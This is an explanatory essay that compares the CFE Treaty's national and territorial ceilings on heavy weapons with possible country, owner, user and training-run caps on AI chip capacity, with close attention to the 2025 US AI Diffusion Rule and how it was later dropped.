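# Limits by country and region on where AI computing capacity is located

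## What the CFE Treaty limited, and how AI computing capacity is counted

A limit by country on AI computing capacity caps how much of that capacity may be located in one country. AI computing capacity means the installed processing power of specialised AI chips, wherever they are and whoever uses them. The largest AI systems need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. The chips are expensive, come from a handful of manufacturers, and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so governments that want some control over AI development often try to control the chips first. An international agreement to limit the total could cap what each company or state owns worldwide, what each country hosts regardless of the owner, or both.

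Arms negotiators have faced this choice before, with tanks. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) of 1990 limited heavy non-nuclear weapons by group of states and by zone. A 1999 agreement to adapt it would have given nearly every member one ceiling for the weapons it held and another for the weapons on its territory. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply such territorial ceilings to AI chips, so the comparison is only an analogy. Its obvious weakness is that a programmer in Norway can use a chip in Bavaria, while a tank has to be moved to where it is needed.

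### The 1990 treaty

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The treaty covered five kinds of equipment on their European land, from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, and set identical ceilings for the two groups. Each group could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft. The states had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to get down to these numbers. For the Soviet Union this meant giving up a numerical advantage that had lasted more than 40 years, as President Bush told the Senate in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991).

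The CFE Treaty aimed both to equalize numbers and to prevent surprise attack, which its preamble calls a high priority (text reproduced in NTI, 1990). TheTREATY's geographic limits come from the second aim, because a ceiling on totals alone treats tanks the same wherever they are. Tanks have to drive or travel by train to the place where they fight. Twenty thousand tanks scattered between Portugal and the Rhine would need time to assemble, and the other side would probably notice, whereas the same tanks parked along the line between the alliances would give hardly any warning.

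The negotiators therefore drew zones inside one another. FAS's *Article III*, a page on which the Federation of American Scientists hosts the US government's analysis of the treaty, sets out the limits for each group's tanks in active units:

- 7,500 in the centre, made up of Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary
- 10,300 in a larger zone that added Britain, France, Denmark, Italy and the western military districts of the Soviet Union
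- 11,800 in a zone that also took in Spain, Portugal and the Soviet districts around Moscow and the Volga
- 16,500 in the whole treaty area, with any tanks beyond that, up to 20,000, in designated storage sites

These figures cannot be added together, because a tank in Germany counted against all four limits at once. The remaining land, which the negotiators called the flanks, ran from Norway and Leningrad in the north to Turkey and the Caucasus in the south. It had its own limit of 4,700 active tanks per group. Without this limit, an alliance could have moved forces out of the centre and massed them at the edges.

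The treaty's "sufficiency rule" also barred any single state from holding more than about a third of the total permitted to both groups together, which for tanks meant 13,300 out of 40,000. According to FAS's *Article VI*, another page of the same US analysis, the rule was meant to stop any one state from building an overwhelming advantage in the weapons most relevant to a large surprise attack. Only the Soviet Union was big enough for the rule to matter. It agreed with its allies on 13,150 tanks, just under the limit.

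Within each group, the members divided the total among themselves, and each was responsible only for its own share. The drafters chose this arrangement because, if the whole group had been responsible, one state's extra tank could have put all its allies in breach. An American tank in Bavaria counted against the United States' share, NATO's total and the limit for the central zone. It did not count against Germany, because the 1990 treaty set no separate limit on equipment located there.

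The treaty counted every tank in the area, whichever branch of the armed forces held it, unless an exception applied, such as those for equipment still in manufacture, equipment used only for research and development, and equipment passing through for no more than seven days. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union argued that the limits did not cover the ground equipment of its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and Strategic Rocket Forces. According to FAS, the dispute stopped the parties from moving towards ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union gave legally binding undertakings about that equipment and agreed to follow the treaty's counting rule in future. The other states had good reason to insist, because a regiment can be transferred from the army to the coastal defence force on paper, whereas moving its tanks to another zone requires trains, which other states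 can see.

The treaty brought numbers down. Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts total holdings at 201,005 pieces of equipment in November 1990 and 130,813 five years later. The limits on where equipment could be kept caused more problems than the limits on totals. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's southern flank, once a rear area, faced the Caucasus, and Russia was fighting in Chechnya. Russia exceeded the flank limits from the end of the reduction period. By its own figures, it had 3,534 armoured combat vehicles in the flank zone in October 1999, a month before it signed an agreement that allowed it 2,140. NATO's members tolerated the breach, partly because it did not affect central Europe and partly because they accepted that Russia had real security concerns there. Russia's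 numbers fell below the new limit by December 2001. Evidently, a limit on where a state keeps equipment within its own territory becomes harder to maintain as soon as the state changes its view of where it needs that equipment.

### National and territorial ceilings

The Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance in March 1991, before the treaty entered into force. Limits for two blocs made little sense once one bloc had gone and some of its former members were asking to join the other. In July 1997 the parties, by then 30, accepted the *Chairman's Final Proposal* (1997) from the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing forum in Vienna. It replaced the bloc structure with ceilings for individual states. The parties signed the finished agreement in Istanbul on 19 November 1999.

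The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) contains two lists. The national ceiling is the most equipment a state may hold anywhere in the treaty area. The territorial ceiling is the most that may be present in a country, whoever owns it, so the host's own tanks and those of its guests draw on the same allowance. Germany, which hosted large allied forces, shows the difference:

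| Category | Each group, 1990 | Any single state, 1990 | Germany's national ceiling, 1999 | Germany's territorial ceiling, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3,281 | 6,772 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 2,255 | 3,407 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 765 | none |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 280 | none |

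If Germany kept its full 3,444 tanks at home, it could agree to host up to 1,260 foreign ones. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks for the whole treaty area, so it could not have put them all in Germany unless Germany kept fewer of its own there. Neither the national ceilings nor the limit on total tanks in Germany would have had that effect alone.

Other states used the gap between the two ceilings differently. Luxembourg had a national ceiling of zero tanks and a territorial ceiling of 143, so it could host tanks but not own any. Poland's ceilings were both 1,730, so every foreign tank that arrived would have taken the place of a Polish one. According to Lachowski, nineteen countries, including all the former Warsaw Pact members, set their two ceilings equal. This mattered to Russia because it meant NATO could expand eastwards without increasing the total number of heavy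 ground weapons in the new member states. A country could still exceed its territorial ceiling for exercises and temporary deployments, in Germany's case by up to 459 tanks in exceptional circumstances. Peace operations under the United Nations or the OSCE did not count towards the ceiling. States could also revise their ceilings, though an increase for one generally required a matching cut by another.

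The table has empty cells because territorial ceilings covered tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, but not aircraft or helicopters, which had only national ceilings. The 1990 treaty's zones did not apply to aircraft either, because their "inherent mobility" made such limits extremely difficult to implement and verify, according to FAS's copy of the US analysis. Russia tried to change this, but in 1997 NATO insisted on ground equipment only, and a US official pointed to the precedent of the existing treaty, Boese reports in *CFE Parties Agree on 'Basic Elements' For Negotiating Adaptation Accord*. Russia's proposal failed again in the talks that led to a preliminary accord in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *CFE Parties Outline Adapted Treaty; Limits to Allow NATO Growth*, NATO again argued that nobody could verify such mobile equipment by territory.

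It is not obvious whether limits on AI chips should follow the treaty's approach to tanks or to aircraft. NATO's stated reason for leaving aircraft out of the territorial ceilings was that an aircraft inspectors count in one country at noon can be in another by two o'clock. Installed chips are closer to tanks for verification, because they sit in racks with power and cooling built around them, and moving a large number takes weeks of work. NATO's reason therefore does not rule out territorial ceilings on chips. But aircraft can also be used far from their bases, and chips on a fast network can be used from even farther away. Whether territorial ceilings on chips would restrain anybody depends on this remote use.

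The United States and Canada had no territorial ceilings because, as Lachowski notes, their territory lay outside the treaty area. An American tank counted toward the limits if it was in Germany but not if it was in Texas. This was sensible for a treaty about surprise attack in Europe, since a tank in Texas would first have to be shipped across the Atlantic. Excluding North America from limits on AI chips would be odd, because the United States hosts more AI computing capacity than any other country and a user in Europe can reach a chip in Texas in a fraction of a second.

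The adaptation never entered into force. Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia had kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew from it on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it too. The zones of 1990 were therefore tried in practice, with good and bad results, but the territorial ceilings that thirty states signed never were.

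### AI chips and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions in AI models, many of them at the same time. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses these chips with their power supply, cooling and network. Many companies that use AI chips own none and rent them from a cloud provider, a firm that runs data centres and sells time on the machines. Customers send in their work over the internet, which is called remote access, so they need not be in the host country, the country where the data centre is located.

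The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing huge amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Thousands of chips work on one training job and must constantly exchange results. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. One request needs only a few chips, and different requests can go to different sites. Much of the hardware can do either kind of work, often switching between them within a day, so a limit on installed chips restricts both.

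Tanks were easier to count than AI computing capacity is. The CFE Treaty defined a battle tank by weight, gun and purpose, and counted all battle tanks equally, so a Soviet T-55 from the 1950s counted for as much as a new Leopard 2. A ceiling on AI computing capacity needs a unit that reflects processing power, because a new chip can do many times the work of one a few years older. If the ceiling limited only the number of chips, an owner could add capacity without exceeding it by replacing old chips with new ones.

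US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with (how many binary digits each has). Bit length is included because operations on shorter numbers take less work. A chip can often do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays roughly the same. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing the total TPP of any stock of chips by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power.

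Take a data centre with 5,000 H100s and 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- TPP of one A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- one A100 in H100-equivalents: 4,992 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.316
- the whole site: 5,000 + 10,000 × 0.316 = 8,160 H100-equivalents

By number of chips, two thirds of the site is A100s. By processing power it is well under half.

TPP measures arithmetic performance but not memory or the links between chips, which often determine how fast a model runs in practice. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, has a TPP of about 2,400 and so counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100. Yet it has more memory than the original H100 and reads from it faster, so it is worth much more than 0.15 of an H100 for inference, where the chip spends much of its time fetching data. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would favour chips of this kind,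 and manufacturers would presumably take advantage of that. H100-equivalents are still a better unit than the number of chips, and anyone can calculate them from the specifications that manufacturers publish.

### Place, owner, operator and user

To count a tank, it was enough to know which country it stood in and which state it belonged to, because the army that owned it also maintained it, crewed it and decided what to do with it. With an AI chip, different parties can fill these roles. In a hypothetical case made up of ordinary business arrangements, a data centre in Norway holds chips owned by an investment fund in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud provider runs the site under contract and rents the chips to a developer in India, who trains a model on them.

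Each role gives a different kind of control. Norway can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or seize the building. The fund can sell the chips, or move them when the contract ends. The American company knows who its customers are, or can find out, and can shut one off within minutes. The Indian developer ends up with the model, and can copy it to another country without moving any chips.

A territorial ceiling would count these chips towards Norway. An owner cap, which limits what one company or state owns across all countries, would count them towards the fund in Abu Dhabi. A user cap, which limits the chips one company or state uses, whether owned or rented, would count them towards the developer in India. None of the three would count them towards the American operator, although it is probably best placed to say what the chips are doing.

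To distinguish the sums, let x(i,j) be the AI computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, that owner i has in country j. These values form a table with a row for each owner and a column for each country.

- Adding x(i,j) over all countries j gives the total of owner i, which an owner cap limits.
- Adding x(i,j) over all owners i gives the total in country j, which a territorial ceiling limits.

The CFE limits fit the same table if x(i,j) is the number of tanks country i has in country j. Germany could have at most 3,444 tanks across the treaty area (the total of its row), and at most 4,704 tanks could be located in Germany (the total of its column). German tanks in Germany, x(Germany, Germany), count toward both totals.

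Adding up computing capacity by owner or by territory gives the same world total. On paper, either kind of limit can therefore cap that total at the sum of the individual limits, provided every owner or every country has one. If any is left out, as North America was under the CFE Treaty, the world total has no cap. Territorial ceilings still allow one company to own all the capacity in a country and more in others, while owner caps allow all the world's capacity to be in one place.

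The table does not record renting. If the Indian developer rents 50,000 H100-equivalents at the site in Norway, no x(i,j) changes, so the totals for owners and countries stay the same. A user cap would need a second table with users in the rows. Inspectors could not fill it in by counting chips, so the figures would have to come from the operators' customer records.

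## Ceilings by country: the argument and the US allocations of January 2025

The case for territorial ceilings on AI computing capacity rests on the reasoning behind the CFE Treaty and a few facts about data centres. The closest any government has come to such ceilings is a US export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The US government issued the rule for different reasons from those that would matter in a treaty, and never enforced it.

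### Why limit capacity by place?

Large data centres are hard to hide or move. An H100 chip, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. A site that size needs a big grid connection and usually planning permission. The host government therefore knows where it is, and can send inspectors, cut off the power or take over the site. It can do this without knowing who owns the chips, which may be difficult to find out if they are owned through a chain of holding companies.

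Another danger is that a host government could seize the data centres on its territory. Suppose a country hosts 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which its own companies own 200,000 and foreign cloud providers own the rest. Under an agreement with only owner caps, every owner might be within its limit. If the government then sent soldiers into the foreign data centres, it would control five times as much capacity within a day, and inspectors would have found no violation the day before. With a territorial ceiling of 400,000, it could end up with at most 400,000. The best reason to have territorial ceilings is probably that, unlike owner caps, they limit how much capacity any one government could take over.

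Seized chips might be of limited use to the host country, because their owners might be able to lock them remotely and spare parts would be hard to get. But the local staff already know how to run the site, and governments do keep foreign equipment when relations break down. In 2022 Russia kept hundreds of airliners that its airlines had leased from foreign companies, and went on flying them. American officials evidently considered the risk for chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, by BIS (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, required the companies it authorised to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips".

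Remote access weakens the case for territorial ceilings, but less than it might seem. A government can normally rent chips abroad, so a ceiling on the chips at home does little to limit its everyday use of AI. In a crisis, however, the countries that host the rented chips can cut it off. It could then count only on the chips on its own soil, so the ceiling would limit what it could do while other countries were trying to stop it.

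The CFE Treaty's zones were there to make a surprise attack difficult. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is a sudden break from an agreement, in which a state puts every chip on its territory, seized ones included, to work on training a system that the agreement forbids. The time this takes is roughly

T = C ÷ (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations the training needs, N is the number of H100-equivalents on the territory, s is the peak speed of an H100 (989 trillion operations a second) and u is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, say 40%. For a training run of 10²⁷ operations:

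- with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, T is about 29 days
- with 100,000 H100-equivalents, T is about 293 days

In ten months, other governments could notice, negotiate, stop chip deliveries or start a programme of their own, while one month would hardly be enough to agree on a response. A ceiling would give them more time in much the same way as the CFE zones did, by making a state's preparations take longer. The calculation assumes that the state can use all its chips for one job, which may overestimate its capacity if the chips are in different cities. It also assumes that nobody finds a way to train the system with less computing power, which is much less likely to hold.

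### What the United States decided in January 2025

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in BIS's press release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries, while helping American AI spread around the world. A White House fact sheet called the first aim "keeping frontier training at home". BIS gives the security reasons in its introduction to the rule, published in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025): advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. BIS also expects large benefits from the same models if vetted organisations run them under secure conditions.

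The administration also wanted to stop smuggling, because chips that the United States would not sell to China were reaching it through other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the limits on quantity partly as an admission that BIS could not police every data centre. With fewer spare chips in the world, fewer would reach China.

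BIS was concerned about which companies and countries would train the best models, and about chips leaving the places it had approved. Both are reasons to care about where chips are, but they differ from the worry about seizure or a sudden break from an agreement.

The rule divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced no limit on quantity.
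- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, could expect BIS to refuse.
- All other countries, from Switzerland, Poland and India to Yemen, could get limited quantities.

BIS looked at a company's headquarters as well as its location. It would treat a firm in Germany as Chinese if the firm's ultimate parent was Chinese. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they were going, so buyers could not avoid it by ordering from a factory in Taiwan.

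For each country in the middle group, the basic limit was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing by 15,800 gives 50,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. A government could get the allocation doubled by signing an agreement with the United States that brought its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy into line with American ones. There were other ways to get chips, too:

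| Route for countries in the middle group | Limit | H100-equivalents | Counted towards the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million TPP per country | about 100,000 | Yes |
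| National authorisation | 5,064 million TPP per company per country by 2027 | about 320,000 | No |
| Universal authorisation | 7% of the company's own capacity per country | no fixed number | No |

National authorisation covered companies that met American security requirements, one country at a time. Its limit rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS could withdraw the authorisation if either government ended the arrangement between them. Universal authorisation was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies and partners, and let them build in most of the world under a single approval.

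A country could therefore host far more chips than its allocation of 50,000, because BIS counted only those it had licensed for the country since the start of 2025 and left out the chips of authorised companies. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company with national authorisation has a separate limit. If a country had used its whole allocation, one nationally authorised company had installed 320,000 H100-equivalents there, and an American cloud provider had placed 140,000 there, or 7% of its 2 million worldwide, the country would host 510,000. That is about ten times its allocation, and other authorised companies could still add more.

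Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a study by an American research firm, also makes the point that a country could get round its cap by working with cloud providers that the US government had vetted. The United States put its tightest limits on capacity held by companies it had not vetted. That fits the aims of BIS well enough. If the aim were to limit what a host government could seize, leaving out foreign cloud providers' chips would make no sense, because those are the chips it might seize.

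### The 7% rule

Companies with universal authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing capacity in the United States and the 18 allies and partners. They could place no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

These percentages limit an owner's holdings by place, so they belong neither with owner caps nor with territorial ceilings. As before, let x(i,j) be the capacity that owner i has in country j, and let X(i) be the owner's total across all countries. Then:

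- x(i,j) ≤ 0.07 × X(i) for each country j in the middle group
- the sum of x(i,j) over all countries in the middle group ≤ 0.25 × X(i)
- x(i,US) ≥ 0.50 × X(i) if the owner is an American company

A company with a million H100-equivalents could have up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole. It would need at least four countries to reach 250,000, because three at the 7% limit would hold only 210,000.

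Unlike an owner cap, the 7% rule does not limit X(i). A company that has reached its limit in Malaysia can install one more chip there after adding about 13 elsewhere. The rule also does not limit Malaysia's total, as a territorial ceiling would, so ten companies of the same size could together put 700,000 H100-equivalents there.

The rule does limit how much of its capacity an owner can lose to one host in the middle group. If Malaysia seized every foreign chip in the country, no authorised company would lose more than 7% of its capacity. An agreement could combine such a rule with territorial ceilings to limit what a host could gain from a seizure.

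Percentage limits favour large companies. A cloud provider with 100,000 H100-equivalents could place only 7,000 in any one country in the middle group, which might be too few for the kind of site its customers wanted. According to CSIS, Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than the 7% limit would allow. A larger rival could have built the same data centres within the limit.

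The percentages covered all chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, but not chips it ran or rented for somebody else. An American company that operated a site for an investment fund in Abu Dhabi would not have had to include the fund's chips, though BIS required separate authorisation for an operator that was not the owner.

### A supplier's rule and a treaty

The CFE states negotiated limits that applied to all of them, whereas the US government set the AI Diffusion Rule's limits for well over a hundred other countries. It consulted allies and industry beforehand, but the countries in the middle group had no vote. Sam Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) fairly describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the world's AI market. The country that controls the supply can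 set such terms as long as its customers have no other supplier.

The United States accepted no ceiling on its own capacity. It required American companies with universal authorisation to keep at least half of their chips at home, whereas a treaty would presumably have set a maximum. CSIS, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the United States already has more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity. Concerns about what a single government could do with the chips on its territory apply to the American government too, and the requirement makes that problem worse.

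Countries in the middle group had equal allocations, which is rather odd given how much their populations differ. Malta, with about half a million people, could get 50,000 H100-equivalents, as could India, with 1.4 billion. The ceilings in the adapted CFE Treaty differed by country because each state proposed its own figures, which needed the others' agreement. Equal allocations are easier to announce, but India seems very unlikely to sign a treaty that contained them.

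A supplier can limit a country's stock of chips without that country's consent by refusing the next shipment. This is a big advantage over a treaty, which needs signatures and inspectors. But refusing a shipment doesn't affect the chips a country already has, and a single government can drop its own rule at any time.

### The objections and the end of the rule

The loudest complaint in Europe was about the list of allies, which put only 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the top group. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were among the 17 left out. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent this bitterly, given their support for American security policy. On the day of the announcement, EU commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

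CSIS suggests that Washington made this choice because it wanted countries whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and chips can leak even from a loyal ally. That may justify treating Poland and Germany differently, but it does not resolve the objection, noted by Rhodium Group, that the rule split the EU's internal market. The rule required authorisation to move chips from Germany to Poland, but goods cross that border without customs checks, so no official would have been there to ask for it. Any territorial ceilings within the EU would face the same difficulty. One ceiling for the whole EU would avoid it, but would allow all the capacity to gather in one member state.

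Nvidia, which had sales to lose, objected on the same day. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would do nothing for American security and would put the country's technological lead at risk. The White House countered the charge that the rule would burden ordinary customers by saying that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because a few very large orders can contain most of the chips.

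The caps were too small for the growth that governments in the middle group had already planned. CSIS names Malaysia as the hardest hit. Its data centre capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023 and was on course to reach about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's newest AI chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, an allocation of 50,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, a fiftieth of the 2027 total. Authorised companies could have used some of the remaining capacity. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, and American officials did not want to make that easier.

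Defenders of the rule replied that it would change little, since more than 75% of AI data centre capacity was already in the top group and few of the other countries were serious contenders in AI. CSIS found this unconvincing. Barring a country from competing is different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. Rhodium Group notes that the rule also gave countries no way to move from the middle group to the top one. CSIS thought that the middle countries might respond by building AI industries that were good enough for most purposes and less dependent on Washington, and by relying more on open models, many of them Chinese.

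But some countries in the middle group would have gained. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one. CSIS also expected the United Arab Emirates to benefit from national authorisation. The rule would have hurt most in countries where chips had been freely available and local companies had big plans.

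None of these predictions was really tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. BIS also described the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block.

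While the simpler rule was pending, the old one stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still mattered. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a new rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Governments had worked out the country allocations in detail but never used them, as with the territorial ceilings of 1999.

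### Fixed numbers get out of date

Rhodium Group and CSIS warned that the caps would become outdated. CSIS calculated that the allocation of 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, both newer Nvidia chips. Assuming that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, it calculated that the allocation would equal fewer than 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027.

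The 13,200 GB300s do as many operations a second as the 50,000 H100s, so the country loses no computing capacity, but it falls behind other countries that keep buying. With a doubling time of 1.9 years, the newest chips are about three times as fast after three years, so a country without a cap that buys the same number of chips each year then adds about three times as much capacity a year. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the cap. CSIS thought that the United States meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind, and a cap that tightens in relative terms serves that purpose rather well.

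Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. A country can therefore do more over time with the same allocation. If a new method halves the operations needed to train a model, 50,000 H100-equivalents can do the work that previously took 100,000.

Another number in the AI Diffusion Rule had the same weakness. BIS would control the export of a closed model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's analysis, notes that in early 2025 this was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models. The threshold could rise, because BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, but it could not fall without a new rule. A developer who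 found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could therefore have stayed below it.

The country allocation would not have stopped anyone from reaching that threshold, because by the formula for T, 50,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS relied on separate conditions to keep such training in the top group of countries, including a ban on authorised companies running it elsewhere without permission.

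Better algorithms are the more serious problem for a treaty meant to give other states time to react. Suppose they cut the operations needed for a given system by two-thirds every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. With a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the 293 days in the earlier example would fall to 98 after one year and 33 after two. To restore the 293 days after two years, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 11,000.

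A ceiling on a country's installed chip capacity would still slow the search for better algorithms there, because researchers need chips to find and test them. It would also limit how many copies of a finished model can run in the country at once. But a ceiling set in one year cannot be expected to give the same protection five years later.

The obvious remedy is to revise the numbers regularly. BIS set no country allocations for the years after 2027, because it said security needs and the industry were changing too fast, and it planned to review the allocations every year. One government can do that on its own, but changing a treaty requires the agreement of its parties. The CFE states had trouble over the flank limits when Russia was the main state asking for a change. Repeatedly lowering a ceiling on computing capacity would be harder still, because countries already at the limit would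 have to switch off or scrap recently bought chips.

Owner caps have the same weakness. As algorithms improve, a company limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents can train better models each year on the same chips, wherever the chips are located. A percentage cap such as the 7% rule adjusts automatically for faster hardware, because the permitted amount grows with the owner's total. But it doesn't adjust for better algorithms, and 7% can become a very large amount of computing capacity if the owner keeps building.

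## Limits that follow the owner or the user

A company that reaches the territorial ceiling in one country can build its next data centre in another. An owner cap prevents it from expanding this way, because the cap counts all the company's chips, wherever they are. If the cap is 500,000 H100-equivalents, a company that already owns that many can move half of them from Norway to Brazil, but it cannot buy more.

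Limits on companies can also apply to the people who decide what the chips do. An Indian developer using a Norwegian data centre chooses what to train there, and the Norwegian government may never find out what it is. The Indian government can fine the company or prosecute its directors even though the chips are thousands of kilometres away. Governments already regulate companies across borders. Accounting rules, for instance, make a parent company include its subsidiaries' property in its own accounts, so some of the figures needed for an owner cap already exist.

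### Owning chips, using chips and training a model

Besides owner caps and user caps, an agreement could include a cap on training runs, which limits how many operations anybody may use to train a single model. The three kinds of cap can give very different results for the same companies. For example, a developer might own 50,000 H100-equivalents and rent 150,000 more from a cloud provider that owns 1,000,000, uses 300,000 itself and rents out the rest.

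| Limit | What counts | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner cap | Chips owned, in all countries | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| User cap | Chips run, owned or rented | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Cap on training runs | Operations spent on one model | 10²⁶ after about 15 days | Depends on what it trains |

An owner cap of 200,000 chips would force the provider to sell most of its chips, including many that it only rents out. The developer could buy another 150,000 and rent as many as it liked. Owner caps are probably the easiest of these limits to check, since purchases leave invoices and inspectors can count chips, but they can miss a company that trains its model on rented chips.

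A user cap is better aimed at the developer. As before, let x(i,j) be the capacity that owner i has in country j, and let y(k,i,j) be the part of it that user k runs. Then:

- adding y(k,i,j) over all owners i and countries j gives the total of user k, which a user cap limits
- adding y(k,i,j) over all users k gives at most x(i,j), because nobody can run more chips than the owner has installed

The second sum can be smaller than x(i,j) because some chips are idle. A company could own a million idle H100-equivalents without using any of its user cap, then switch them on within a day. User caps alone therefore give little protection against a sudden break from an agreement.

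These limits also need to cap the computing capacity a company uses at any one time, rather than its average over a year. A developer limited to a yearly average of 100,000 H100-equivalents could rent 1.2 million for one month and none for the other eleven. It could then finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 24 days, compared with 293 days on 100,000.

A cap on training runs limits the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how many chips the developer has. If the developer in the table ran all 200,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. A cap at that level would make it stop training that model, but it could start another the next day. It could train about 25 models in a year and run as many copies of each as its chips allowed. It might also try to pass off further training of an old model as a new run. An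 agreement would therefore have to count all the operations in a model's history, including those another company used to train the model before the developer downloaded it and trained it further.

A treaty draft from 2023 centred on this kind of cap. It proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing, along with emergency response plans, protection for whistleblowers and negotiations on an agency to enforce the treaty. Later drafts kept a limit on training but added controls on the chips themselves, including rules about where owners may keep them. This addition was sensible because a forbidden training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre from outside the building, so inspectors have to know where the chips are before they can check how the chips are being used.

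### The American rule of November 2026

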